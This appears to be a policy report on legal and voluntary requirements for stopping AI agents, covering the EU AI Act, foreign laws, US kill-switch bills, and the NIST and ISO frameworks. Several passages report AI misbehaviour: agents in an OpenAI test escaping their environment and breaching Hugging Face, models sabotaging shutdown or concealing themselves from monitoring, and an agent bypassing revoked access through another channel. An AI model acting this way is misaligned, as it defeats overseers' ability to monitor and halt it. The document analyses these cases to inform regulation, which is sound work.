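Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers eight areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor, and their providers can do the assessment themselves if they fully apply the official standards. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products, which may involve an outside assessor.

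The software firm therefore checks its own agent. It reviews its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the agent in an EU database. Article 9 requires the firm to test the agent for compliance with the Act, but the firm chooses the test and judges the result, so a recruiter who needs to stop the agent may be the first person outside the firm to use the stop button.

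An outside assessor wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance testing, which relies on checklists and quality thresholds, can't easily establish whether human oversight is effective. The stop is easier to check, since a test with dummy emails would be enough. Finding out whether a recruiter would notice the fault in time would require experiments with people.

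The EU database may help buyers more than the self-assessment does. Providers of most Annex III systems will have to publish their instructions for use there, and these must describe the oversight measures. Law enforcement and migration systems are exempt. A retailer could then compare the stop functions that providers claim for competing AI recruitment agents, though it would still have to test them itself.

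### Agents outside the high-risk list

Article 14 does not require suppliers to provide a stop for a coding agent that writes a company's software and installs it on live servers, or for a purchasing agent that reads stock levels and orders goods, because neither task appears in Annex III. Yet Perez notes that an agent can erase an entire filesystem, and a purchasing agent could order 10,000 pallets overnight instead of 1,000. Separate rules cover the underlying models, but they contain no equivalent of Article 14 for the user.

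The Act classifies systems by their intended use. A tool that only ranks CVs is high-risk, while an agent that can delete a company's records usually isn't. A coding agent could still come under the duty if, for example, its supplier also intended it to evaluate the programmers' performance, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

Suppose the retailer buys a general-purpose workflow agent and sets it to screen job applications. Because this is a high-risk use, the retailer becomes the agent's provider, just as it would by rebranding. The original supplier must normally cooperate with the retailer, but Article 25(2) removes this obligation if the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. If the terms of sale include such a restriction, the retailer could have to meet its legal duty as provider with little help.

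The 2021 cost study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, but it predates the commercial market for agents, so it can't show how much of that market the duty leaves uncovered. That share is probably large. The duty doesn't cover coding agents, purchasing agents, or the general workflow platforms in Staufer and colleagues' index unless someone uses them for a listed purpose.

### The 2026 delay

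Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed it. The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were late technical standards and countries' delays in setting up their authorities.

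The Omnibus changed the rules around the stop duty but not its wording. Its amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, leaving Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

The written agreement that a provider must have with its suppliers now expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and a breach can lead to a fine. This gives the software firm a stronger basis for asking the AI developer what will happen to unfinished requests when the agent stops.

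Another change stops the Act from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where existing law protects people equally well. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

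The exemption for older systems could matter more to buyers. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. A software firm that sold its first recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore offer the identical agent to new customers in 2029 without a stop function. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Software changes often, and replacing the language model might well count as a significant change, so many exemptions could be short.

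The delay also makes the provision's effects hard to study. There are no compliance rates or fines yet, and no court has interpreted "safe state". A supplier that advertises a stop today may be responding to customers or preparing for the deadline, and its sales figures can't show which. Even after December 2027, anyone comparing products will have to separate new systems from exempt ones.

### The draft standard

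A harmonised standard is supposed to supply the details that Article 14 leaves open. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption. In practice, the standard will define what counts as an adequate stop for a firm that assesses its own compliance.

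Germany's standards body, DIN, published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and set 7 October as the deadline for comments. The draft's contents list has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, followed by one called "Safe state transition". That clause is about a page long at most. The word "transition" suggests a controlled stop rather than a sudden loss of power, although the draft could still change.

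Other headings in the draft address the timing problem, including "Reaction timeframe" and one on cases in which people cannot technically intervene in real time. The draft also distinguishes three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. For the recruitment agent, an alert about hundreds of blank scores could prevent the rejections, whereas a weekly review would find them only after they had been sent. Whether the final standard prevents such errors will depend largely on when it allows a supplier to rely on review alone.

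The oversight standard could be ready before the new deadline, judging roughly by the progress of a related standard on quality management. In October 2025, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that public consultation on the quality management standard would begin within weeks. The formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which still lists it as not harmonised. At that pace, the vote on the oversight standard would close around March 2027, leaving the Commission about eight months to cite it before the duty applies.

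CEN and CENELEC have also adopted a temporary shortcut. If a consultation on a draft ends positively, they can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. Using the shortcut on the oversight draft would save time, but an objection to a vague safe-state clause might not be addressed until after publication.

The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, and on deployers' duties. The Omnibus sets no deadline for these guidelines, although it states that supporting measures should be in place "in due time". They would be useful for questions that a technical standard can't easily answer, such as how much evidence obliges a retailer to suspend its agent.

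### Should the Act define a safe state?

The best defence of the open wording is that it has to cover very different systems, and a legal definition written for one could be harmful for another. A credit-scoring tool can stop at once with little danger, but an AI system that controls pumps in a water network may first have to hand them over to an operator, because an abrupt halt could cut off the supply.

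The open wording also suits newer systems fairly well. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before companies could buy agents that send emails and place orders, yet "a similar procedure" is broad enough to include revoking a password. Standards bodies can update a technical specification without asking the European Parliament to amend a law. But this defence depends on standards arriving on time, and their lateness was one of the main reasons for the 2026 delay.

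The Act could adopt a compromise from machinery safety by defining the result of a safe halt and leaving the method to standards. The three stop categories for machinery apply to machines as different as a conveyor and a metal press, and the manufacturer chooses among them after assessing the risks. For AI, the Act could require that the system take no further action, that the deployer receive a list of unfinished work, and that only an authorised person restart the system. The variety of AI systems is a better reason to leave the method open than to omit a minimum result. Until the standard is final, the software firm's safest course is to meet these requirements, since doing so would satisfy most plausible readings of Article 14.

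## Stop requirements in other laws and in US bills

No other AI law defines a safe halt either. Perez reached this conclusion in October 2026 after examining forty instruments, including laws from the EU, the United States, China, Korea and Vietnam. He found that only seven contain a binding stop requirement. Three of the seven can be used to halt a running AI system: Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, and the EU AI Act. The other four work indirectly, for example by suspending a service or ending one customer's right to use the system.

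### How Perez counted

Perez chose instruments that mainly govern AI systems or services, and added technical standards and companies' own safety policies. A provision counts as a binding stop requirement if it requires a stop capability, obliges a private party to stop, or lets a public authority order a halt.

Seven in forty understates how common stop requirements are among actual laws. The forty include international declarations, technical standards and corporate policies, few of which could bind anyone. They also include thirteen US state statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although all of them address users in distress. Excluding the international, technical and corporate documents and two White House documents, and counting the chatbot statutes as one, leaves fourteen laws and regulations, half of which contain a stop requirement. Still, only three apply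 to a running system, so the recount does not change his more important finding.

He includes some laws that fit only loosely. He counts California's AI Transparency Act because it requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made, although everyone else can keep using the system. It is odd that California sets a deadline in hours for a missing label when the EU sets none for suspending an AI recruitment agent that may be violating applicants' rights.

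His exclusions matter more, because they make the survey understate what governments can stop in practice. He leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas rule requiring the state to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't safe to operate. He also leaves out measures that affect a single user. A Chinese measure, for example, requires companion services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, which is the closest thing in his material to a stop button for ordinary people. The US government's order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 also falls outside the count, because it was an export control.

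### Korea, Vietnam and China

Since 2020, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

However, the Act does not require anyone to build the shutdown function. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum safety measures that include the function, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company without the function could presumably claim good cause for not using it. A second Korean law, enacted in 2025, funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown, which suggests that the power still existed mainly in law rather than in practice. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because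 every agency head holds it and no agency is in charge.

A recruitment agent that wrongly rejects 600 people doesn't threaten anyone's life or body, so this power would not apply. The newer law, the Framework Act on AI, is more relevant because it treats hiring as a high-impact use. Providers of high-impact AI must arrange human oversight. The minister can order a company that breaches this duty to end or correct the violation, but only after an investigation, and by then the queued rejections would have gone out.

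Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. The authorities can also require a suspension and, unlike EU authorities, don't have to give the company time to act first.

Under Vietnam's law, systems that were already running when it took effect have 12 months from that date to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. Until that deadline, the authority can have them suspended or shut down if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. The matching provision for new systems applies only after a serious incident. Perez finds only one other risk-based trigger in his survey that doesn't depend on the company's own judgement, which is imminent harm in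 Korea.

China's rules are mainly about content. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to stop offering the service. For a large provider, that order is a more serious sanction than the fines, which reach only 200,000 yuan even where the violation has harmed people's health.

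### California's SB 1047 and its successors

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant halting a model's training and stopping the operation of the model and every modified version under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

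Legislators added the words "under the developer's control" in response to an objection from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so a duty to shut down every copy would in effect have banned open release. The amendment made compliance possible by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls. However, a developer could then have fully complied while thousands of downloaded copies kept running.

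SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to state in advance when they would shut it down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. The same objection applies to the federal bill now before Congress, which also uses a cost threshold.

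California's next major AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. Developers normally have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law allows the official who receives the report to stop the model.

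California's PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill that also failed, contained the most complete stop rule of these proposals, but it covered only companion chatbots. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator employed by the operator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. The bill thus specified the trigger, the activity to halt and who could allow it to resume, which is much easier to do for one kind of chatbot than for every AI agent.

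### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In addition to setting thresholds of $100 million in computing and $500 million in yearly revenue, it applies only to companies that operate the AI system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer the technology to others through a hosted service or similar interface. Affiliates' revenue from the technology counts towards the $500 million.

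The definition includes products built on a covered system, so the bill could apply to a large business-software company whose agents run on another developer's model. It would not apply to the retailer in the recruitment example, whatever its size, because the retailer doesn't offer the technology to others. The bill probably would not apply to a developer that only publishes its model for download, either.

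These limits could change, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to revise the definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities and how the developer distributes the model. A later rule could therefore cover smaller suppliers without another vote in Congress.

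A covered company would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs
- terminate users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

Of the four measures, suspending a single account would be the most useful for the recruitment agent, because it would prevent the 350 unwritten rejections without disrupting other customers. But all four act on the AI system or on access to it, so if the covered system is only the language model, none would stop the software firm's program from sending the 50 letters it already holds. The retailer would also gain no control of its own, since the developer or the government would identify the account to suspend.

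CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The last option would matter most to customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. A company with a tested backup could keep hiring while the main model was down, but the bill doesn't require CISA to make developers provide a backup.

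### Orders and penalties

Homeland Security could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

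The thresholds for deaths and damage are high, but the other triggers don't require any harm. The loss-of-control definition is especially broad, and an official could stretch it to cover fairly ordinary software faults.

The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would not gain direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. The bill doesn't require routine tests before an emergency, though CISA could probably use its investigative powers to request a demonstration.

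The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to respond. If it didn't respond, the request would fail. The order would remain in force throughout, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department corrected it. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives customers no comparable right, even if they lose a system that was working properly.

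The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. A company that has just reached the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so either maximum fine would exceed that revenue. But $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, and a developer with more revenue than that might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down. The bill therefore also allows the attorney general to seek a court order.

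The penalties have a further weakness. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption might cover a shutdown control that failed in an emergency, even though that is when the control has to work.

### Why the bill might miss the Hugging Face breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover such an incident. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal OpenAI test that involved an unreleased model.

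OpenAI would have a plausible defence because the bill does not define "other structured testing". Critics could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had escaped from theirs. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, so an exclusion for testing is reasonable, but it would make more sense if it ended once a system affected somebody outside the test.

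The dates partly explain the poor fit. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach gave the bill publicity, but its sponsors had drafted the exclusion before the disclosure and kept it afterward.

### Where the bills stood after the midterm elections

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, listed eleven cosponsors by early October, including two Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in their leadership. The bill would also need approval from the Senate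 and the president.

A second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, is closer to what a business needs for its own agents. It would have NIST write standards for finding, monitoring and cutting off dangerous agents on government and company networks. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported its introduction in September. This bill too will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. The approach suits the recruitment agent better than shutting down the underlying model, because the retailer's own staff could use such standards to revoke the agent's access to mail and personnel records. But NIST standards normally bind a company only when a law or contract requires it to follow them.

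A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would, as introduced, stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people more strongly. The restricted areas do not include shutdown powers, so California might still be able to adopt the emergency power that Newsom now wants. That power would be harder to use if the state could not also require developers to report incidents.

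### Who should decide, and what should stop

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left three matters dangerously unclear: who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the first by naming the department, the officials it must consult and the court that hears appeals. It is weaker on the other two, because it doesn't say which measure fits which incident and because loss of control could be read very broadly.

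Supporters think the government lacks authority it needs. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. A company may also hesitate to stop a profitable product, which is a good reason to let someone else give the order, though not necessarily to let a government department do so without a time limit.

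Perez offers a better model, in which an agency could order a halt to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity, give reasons, state the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date or restart conditions for orders, so a company could fix the fault and still not know when it may resume service. Perez would also direct orders at computing providers and at the gateways that connect agents to their tools, and an order to a gateway could have blocked the 50 letters.

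Critics quoted in the trade press doubt that a developer-held switch would stop much. In Computer Weekly, a commentator named Marlin raises the problem of actions already taken, and adds that no US order can reach criminals who run open or foreign copies. He considers detection the bottleneck, since nobody can shut down what they haven't noticed. He also warns that attackers could steal the switch, fake an order or hold the control for ransom. These are strong reasons to authenticate orders and improve monitoring, but they don't show that developers should lack the ability to stop the systems they host.

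A supporter and a critic of the bill disagree about whether the ability to shut down agents would attract customers, and neither offers sales figures. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, who supports the bill, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers their competitors can't. The critic, in CyberScoop, asks what foreign government would want American agents if developers had to keep a remote kill switch ready.

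Beall could be right about customers who want reassurance, but a mandate would reduce that advantage by giving it to every covered developer. CyberScoop's critic raises a fair concern about supplier-held switches, but foreign customers already face that risk, since Anthropic's withdrawal in June did not depend on a kill-switch law. The bill might make a cut-off somewhat more predictable by requiring a defined incident, notice to users and a right of appeal, although it would leave the government's export-control powers in place.

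### Which measures reach ordinary business agents

| Measure | Status | Effect on the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's emergency shutdown | In force | None, unless the agent endangers life or body |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | In force | The minister can order the provider to end a breach after an investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | In force | Applies if the fault counts as a serious incident |
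| China's 2023 and 2026 measures | In force | Probably none, because they target services offered to the public |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | None directly; covered large-model developers and some computing clusters |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Covers the developer of the underlying model, but not the small software firm |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | Could supply standards for the retailer to cut off the agent on its own network |

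Of the laws already in force, Korea's and Vietnam's are the most likely to affect a small supplier of business agents, but neither expressly requires such a supplier to build a stop control. The AI Kill Switch Act would require one, but it is aimed at companies with very large AI revenues. Even if Congress passed it, the software firm could still sell its recruitment agent in the United States without a stop control unless another law or a customer required one.

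## Voluntary standards: the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

A customer that wants a stop control but has no law to rely on can ask suppliers to follow a published standard. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside a company, are especially relevant to business software. Both date from 2023 and are voluntary. An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST issues no certificates for its framework. Both cover switching systems off, but neither sets a maximum stopping time.

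### How the NIST framework is built

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities, Map covers working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the response when something goes wrong. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes a result rather than a method. For example, GOVERN 1.6 calls for a way to inventory AI systems, and the organisation decides whether to use a database or a spreadsheet.

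Organisations that develop, deploy or acquire AI can use the framework, so it suits both the software firm and the retailer in the recruitment example. NIST's online companion, the *AI RMF Playbook*, suggests actions for every subcategory, and users may adopt as many or as few as they like. In 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems such as language models.

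### The provisions on stopping

MANAGE 2.4 comes closest to a stop requirement. It calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results don't match its intended use. Superseding a system means bypassing it, so if the recruitment agent misread scanned CVs, recruiters could score those by hand while the agent handled the rest. They could also disengage the agent from the mail account or deactivate it.

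NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, lists occasions for such a step, including when a risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance and when nobody can fix an approaching danger in time. This usefully extends the trigger to systems that are working as intended. For example, if the retailer had told the agent to reject anyone with a gap in employment, the risk of unlawful discrimination could be more than the retailer accepts, even though the agent was following its instructions.

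Perez counts MANAGE 2.4, like Article 14, among the stop requirements that do not specify the details. NIST does expect the organisation to choose who may stop a system. Under MEASURE 2.6, a system should also be able to "fail safely", and safety metrics should reflect response times for failures. But NIST neither defines a safe failure nor sets a response time, so the retailer has to decide whether a halt that takes eleven minutes is good enough.

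GOVERN 1.7 covers decommissioning, the planned retirement of a system. In the Playbook, NIST warns that indiscriminate termination or deletion can increase risk, because investigators may need the system later or the law may require the organisation to keep its data. If the retailer hastily deleted the recruitment agent, it could lose the list of people the agent had wrongly rejected. The Playbook also suggests preserving whatever is needed to run the retired system again, including usernames and passwords. The retailer should store these credentials where the agent can't reach them and cancel any that still work, or the retired agent could still send emails.

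Under MAP 3.5, the organisation should define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. Assessing them is the demanding part, because as well as naming a recruiter as overseer, the retailer should find out whether she would notice 600 blank scores and whether she has the access to act on them. The subcategory gives no method or pass mark for this.

Under MANAGE 4.1, the plan for monitoring a system after deployment should include ways to collect input from users, let people appeal or override a result, respond to incidents and recover from them. With such a plan, a shop manager who hears from ten puzzled applicants but has no authority to stop the agent would at least know whom to tell.

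The framework also recommends, in GOVERN 6.2, that organisations have contingency processes for failures in third-party AI systems they consider high-risk. A retailer that followed this advice would have had a fallback, perhaps a second model or a rota of human reviewers, when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026.

In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the US privacy group EPIC reads the Manage function as urging companies to stop using AI tools that evaluation shows to be untrustworthy. That is a fair reading of much of the text, but giving up a product is different from halting it in an emergency. The retailer could give up the product by cancelling its subscription at the end of the month, but an emergency halt requires a control that works right away.

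### What an organisation would show as proof

For MANAGE 2.4, NIST suggests reviewing bypass procedures and incident thresholds regularly, arranging backup systems, preserving evidence, investigating the cause of each halt and setting criteria for putting a system back into use. A company could keep much of this on one page, as in the following invented record for the recruitment agent.

| Item | Entry |
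|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 20 blank scores in an hour, or a recruiter's report of several wrong rejections |
| Person responsible | Duty recruiter; the IT manager on call at night and at weekends. Neither needs further approval |
| Halting site | The agent's access to the mail account first, then the program, which the software firm stops on request |
| Fallback | The IT manager revokes all the agent's passwords, and recruiters score applications by hand |
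| Evidence | Copy the logs, the outgoing queue and the list of sent rejections before restarting anything |
| Restart | The head of recruitment approves it after 50 scanned test CVs receive correct scores |
| Test date | 14 October 2026. Of 50 dummy rejections, 3 arrived after the halt. The program stopped after 11 minutes. Next test: January 2027 |

This trigger would have alerted the recruiter after the twenty-first blank score in an hour, but without it she noticed the fault only after 600 applicants had fallen below the cut-off. Software would have to count the blank scores, since a recruiter is unlikely to count them by hand.

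The test entry is the most valuable, because everything above it describes what people intend to do. It is also the easiest to leave out while following NIST's suggestions, because none of the actions listed under MANAGE 2.4 is to test halting the system. Under the neighbouring subcategory, MANAGE 2.3, NIST suggests that organisations verify their processes for deactivating systems, but it doesn't specify how or how often. A buyer should therefore ask for the date and result of the last test, and repeat the test if possible.

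### ISO/IEC 42001

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, audits and corrections through which a company controls its AI work. One annex lists controls, and a second gives guidance on implementing them. A company has to compare its own measures with the listed controls, but it may omit a control if it can justify doing so.

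Only the guidance mentions stopping a system. Its advice on technical documentation mentions a plan for managing failures, which might describe, for example, rolling the system back or turning off features. A company could describe a different response and still satisfy the control.

Neither example is quite the same as a stop. Rolling the recruitment agent back to last week's version would fix the fault with scanned CVs if an update had caused it, but the older version would keep sending letters, including any wrong ones still in the queue. Turning off the email feature would be more useful, provided the agent had no other way to reach applicants.

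NIST's published comparison of its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the standard deals with stopping AI systems only indirectly.

| NIST subcategory | Related topics in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| MANAGE 2.4, deactivation | Intended use, information for users, technical documentation, responsible design and development |
| GOVERN 1.7, decommissioning | Operation and monitoring |
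| MAP 3.5, human oversight | Responsible design and development, technical documentation, information for users |
| MANAGE 4.1, monitoring after deployment | Internal audit, operation and monitoring, external reporting, customers |

All four topics matched to MANAGE 2.4 come from the guidance annex, and none of their titles refers to stopping. Only one match in the whole table, the internal audit, comes from the main clauses.

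### What a certificate shows about a stop

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how a company manages its AI work. Before it is awarded, an auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records. If the company's procedures required a quarterly test of an AI system's stop function and nobody had run one since spring, a good auditor would probably find out. But the auditor does not have to test the stop function directly.

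The audit is better suited to finding organisational faults than technical ones. An interview about roles and competence could reveal that a recruiter has no administrator account or that nobody staffs the support desk at night, but it would not reveal that a stop command fails to reach the mail program.

A company also chooses which activities its certified management system covers, so the software firm might certify the team that builds its payroll product and leave out the recruitment agent. A buyer should read the certificate's scope and ask which controls the supplier excluded. The certificate also doesn't give the software firm the EU's presumption that its agent complies with Article 14, because the Commission hasn't cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal.

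### How voluntary text gains force

Some lawmakers reward companies for following these documents. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The defence would matter little in the recruitment example, because the law mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as deploying AI in order to discriminate unlawfully, and the fault with the scanned CVs was an accident.

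Colorado's 2024 AI law was closer to the example because it covered hiring systems and did not depend on intent. As enacted, it offered a defence to a company that found and cured a violation and followed either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, while they considered rewriting it. The 2024 text illustrates how a state can reward the use of a voluntary standard, but a supplier shouldn't rely on the defence without checking the law's current wording.

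Both defences leave unclear how a company can "comply" with a document whose users may choose which parts to follow. A court would have to decide whether a firm that skipped MANAGE 2.4 had still followed the framework closely enough. Until one does, a supplier that wants the protection has a reason to keep a record like the one above.

Supervisors can have a similar effect without issuing a rule. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework for assessing AI and agents. Its six pillars cover some of the same questions as NIST's four functions. Examiners look at who monitors an agent and whether the bank can contain a failure while critical business continues. The OCC also ties the strength of controls to the possible damage, so a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal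 documents. Banks that expect these questions from examiners will probably ask their software suppliers the same questions.

Contracts are the most direct way to make the AI framework binding. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, published on Mondaq, notes that federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, already require government contractors to implement SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security controls. Contracts could require the AI framework in the same way, but it would be a poorer contract term. A supplier either implements a security control such as limiting failed logins or doesn't, whereas a promise to "follow the NIST AI RMF" commits the software firm to very little. The retailer would therefore need to name MANAGE 2.4 in the contract and specify how quickly the system must stop.

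Voluntary guidance can also influence what courts regard as reasonable care. Frances Green, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, predicts this in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* for a set of incident practices that NIST and two other agencies published in October 2026. She expects their definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. She belongs to a task force of NIST's AI Consortium and advises companies on such matters, so she isn't neutral, but her prediction is plausible because, after an accident, a claimant's lawyer would ask why the supplier had ignored government guidance.

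### The revision and the new work on agents

As of August 2026, NIST was still revising the framework and planned to update the Playbook afterwards. The White House had told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now notes above the original text. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

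None of the three topics marked for removal concerns stopping AI systems. But GOVERN 3.2, which covers the roles of people who oversee AI systems, is in a category on workforce diversity. If NIST deletes that category, it will have to move GOVERN 3.2 or lose it. The choice could also affect legal protection, because the Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile.

Most of the new material on stopping has come from outside the revision. In February 2026 NIST launched a programme on standards for AI agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its three aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement doesn't mention stopping agents, but the identity work could help companies give each agent its own revocable login. The law firm Pillsbury (2026)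 advised financial institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence procurement and supervision.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is much more explicit. It recommends mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", along with drills and a policy that software can enforce automatically. It calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. According to The National Law Review, it also advises companies to shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials the agents used. Before a restart, a company should confirm that its shutdown mechanisms work and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

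This advice adds a working test of the stop and a fuller procedure for resuming, both of which are missing from MANAGE 2.4. For the recruitment agent, a replay would mean feeding the same scanned CVs to the repaired version with the mail account disconnected.

However, the practices may not apply to that agent. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to deployers. The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent that scores blank CVs badly is malfunctioning, but it hasn't compromised any control. If it lost its mail access and began messaging applicants through the personnel database instead, that would fit the definition much better.

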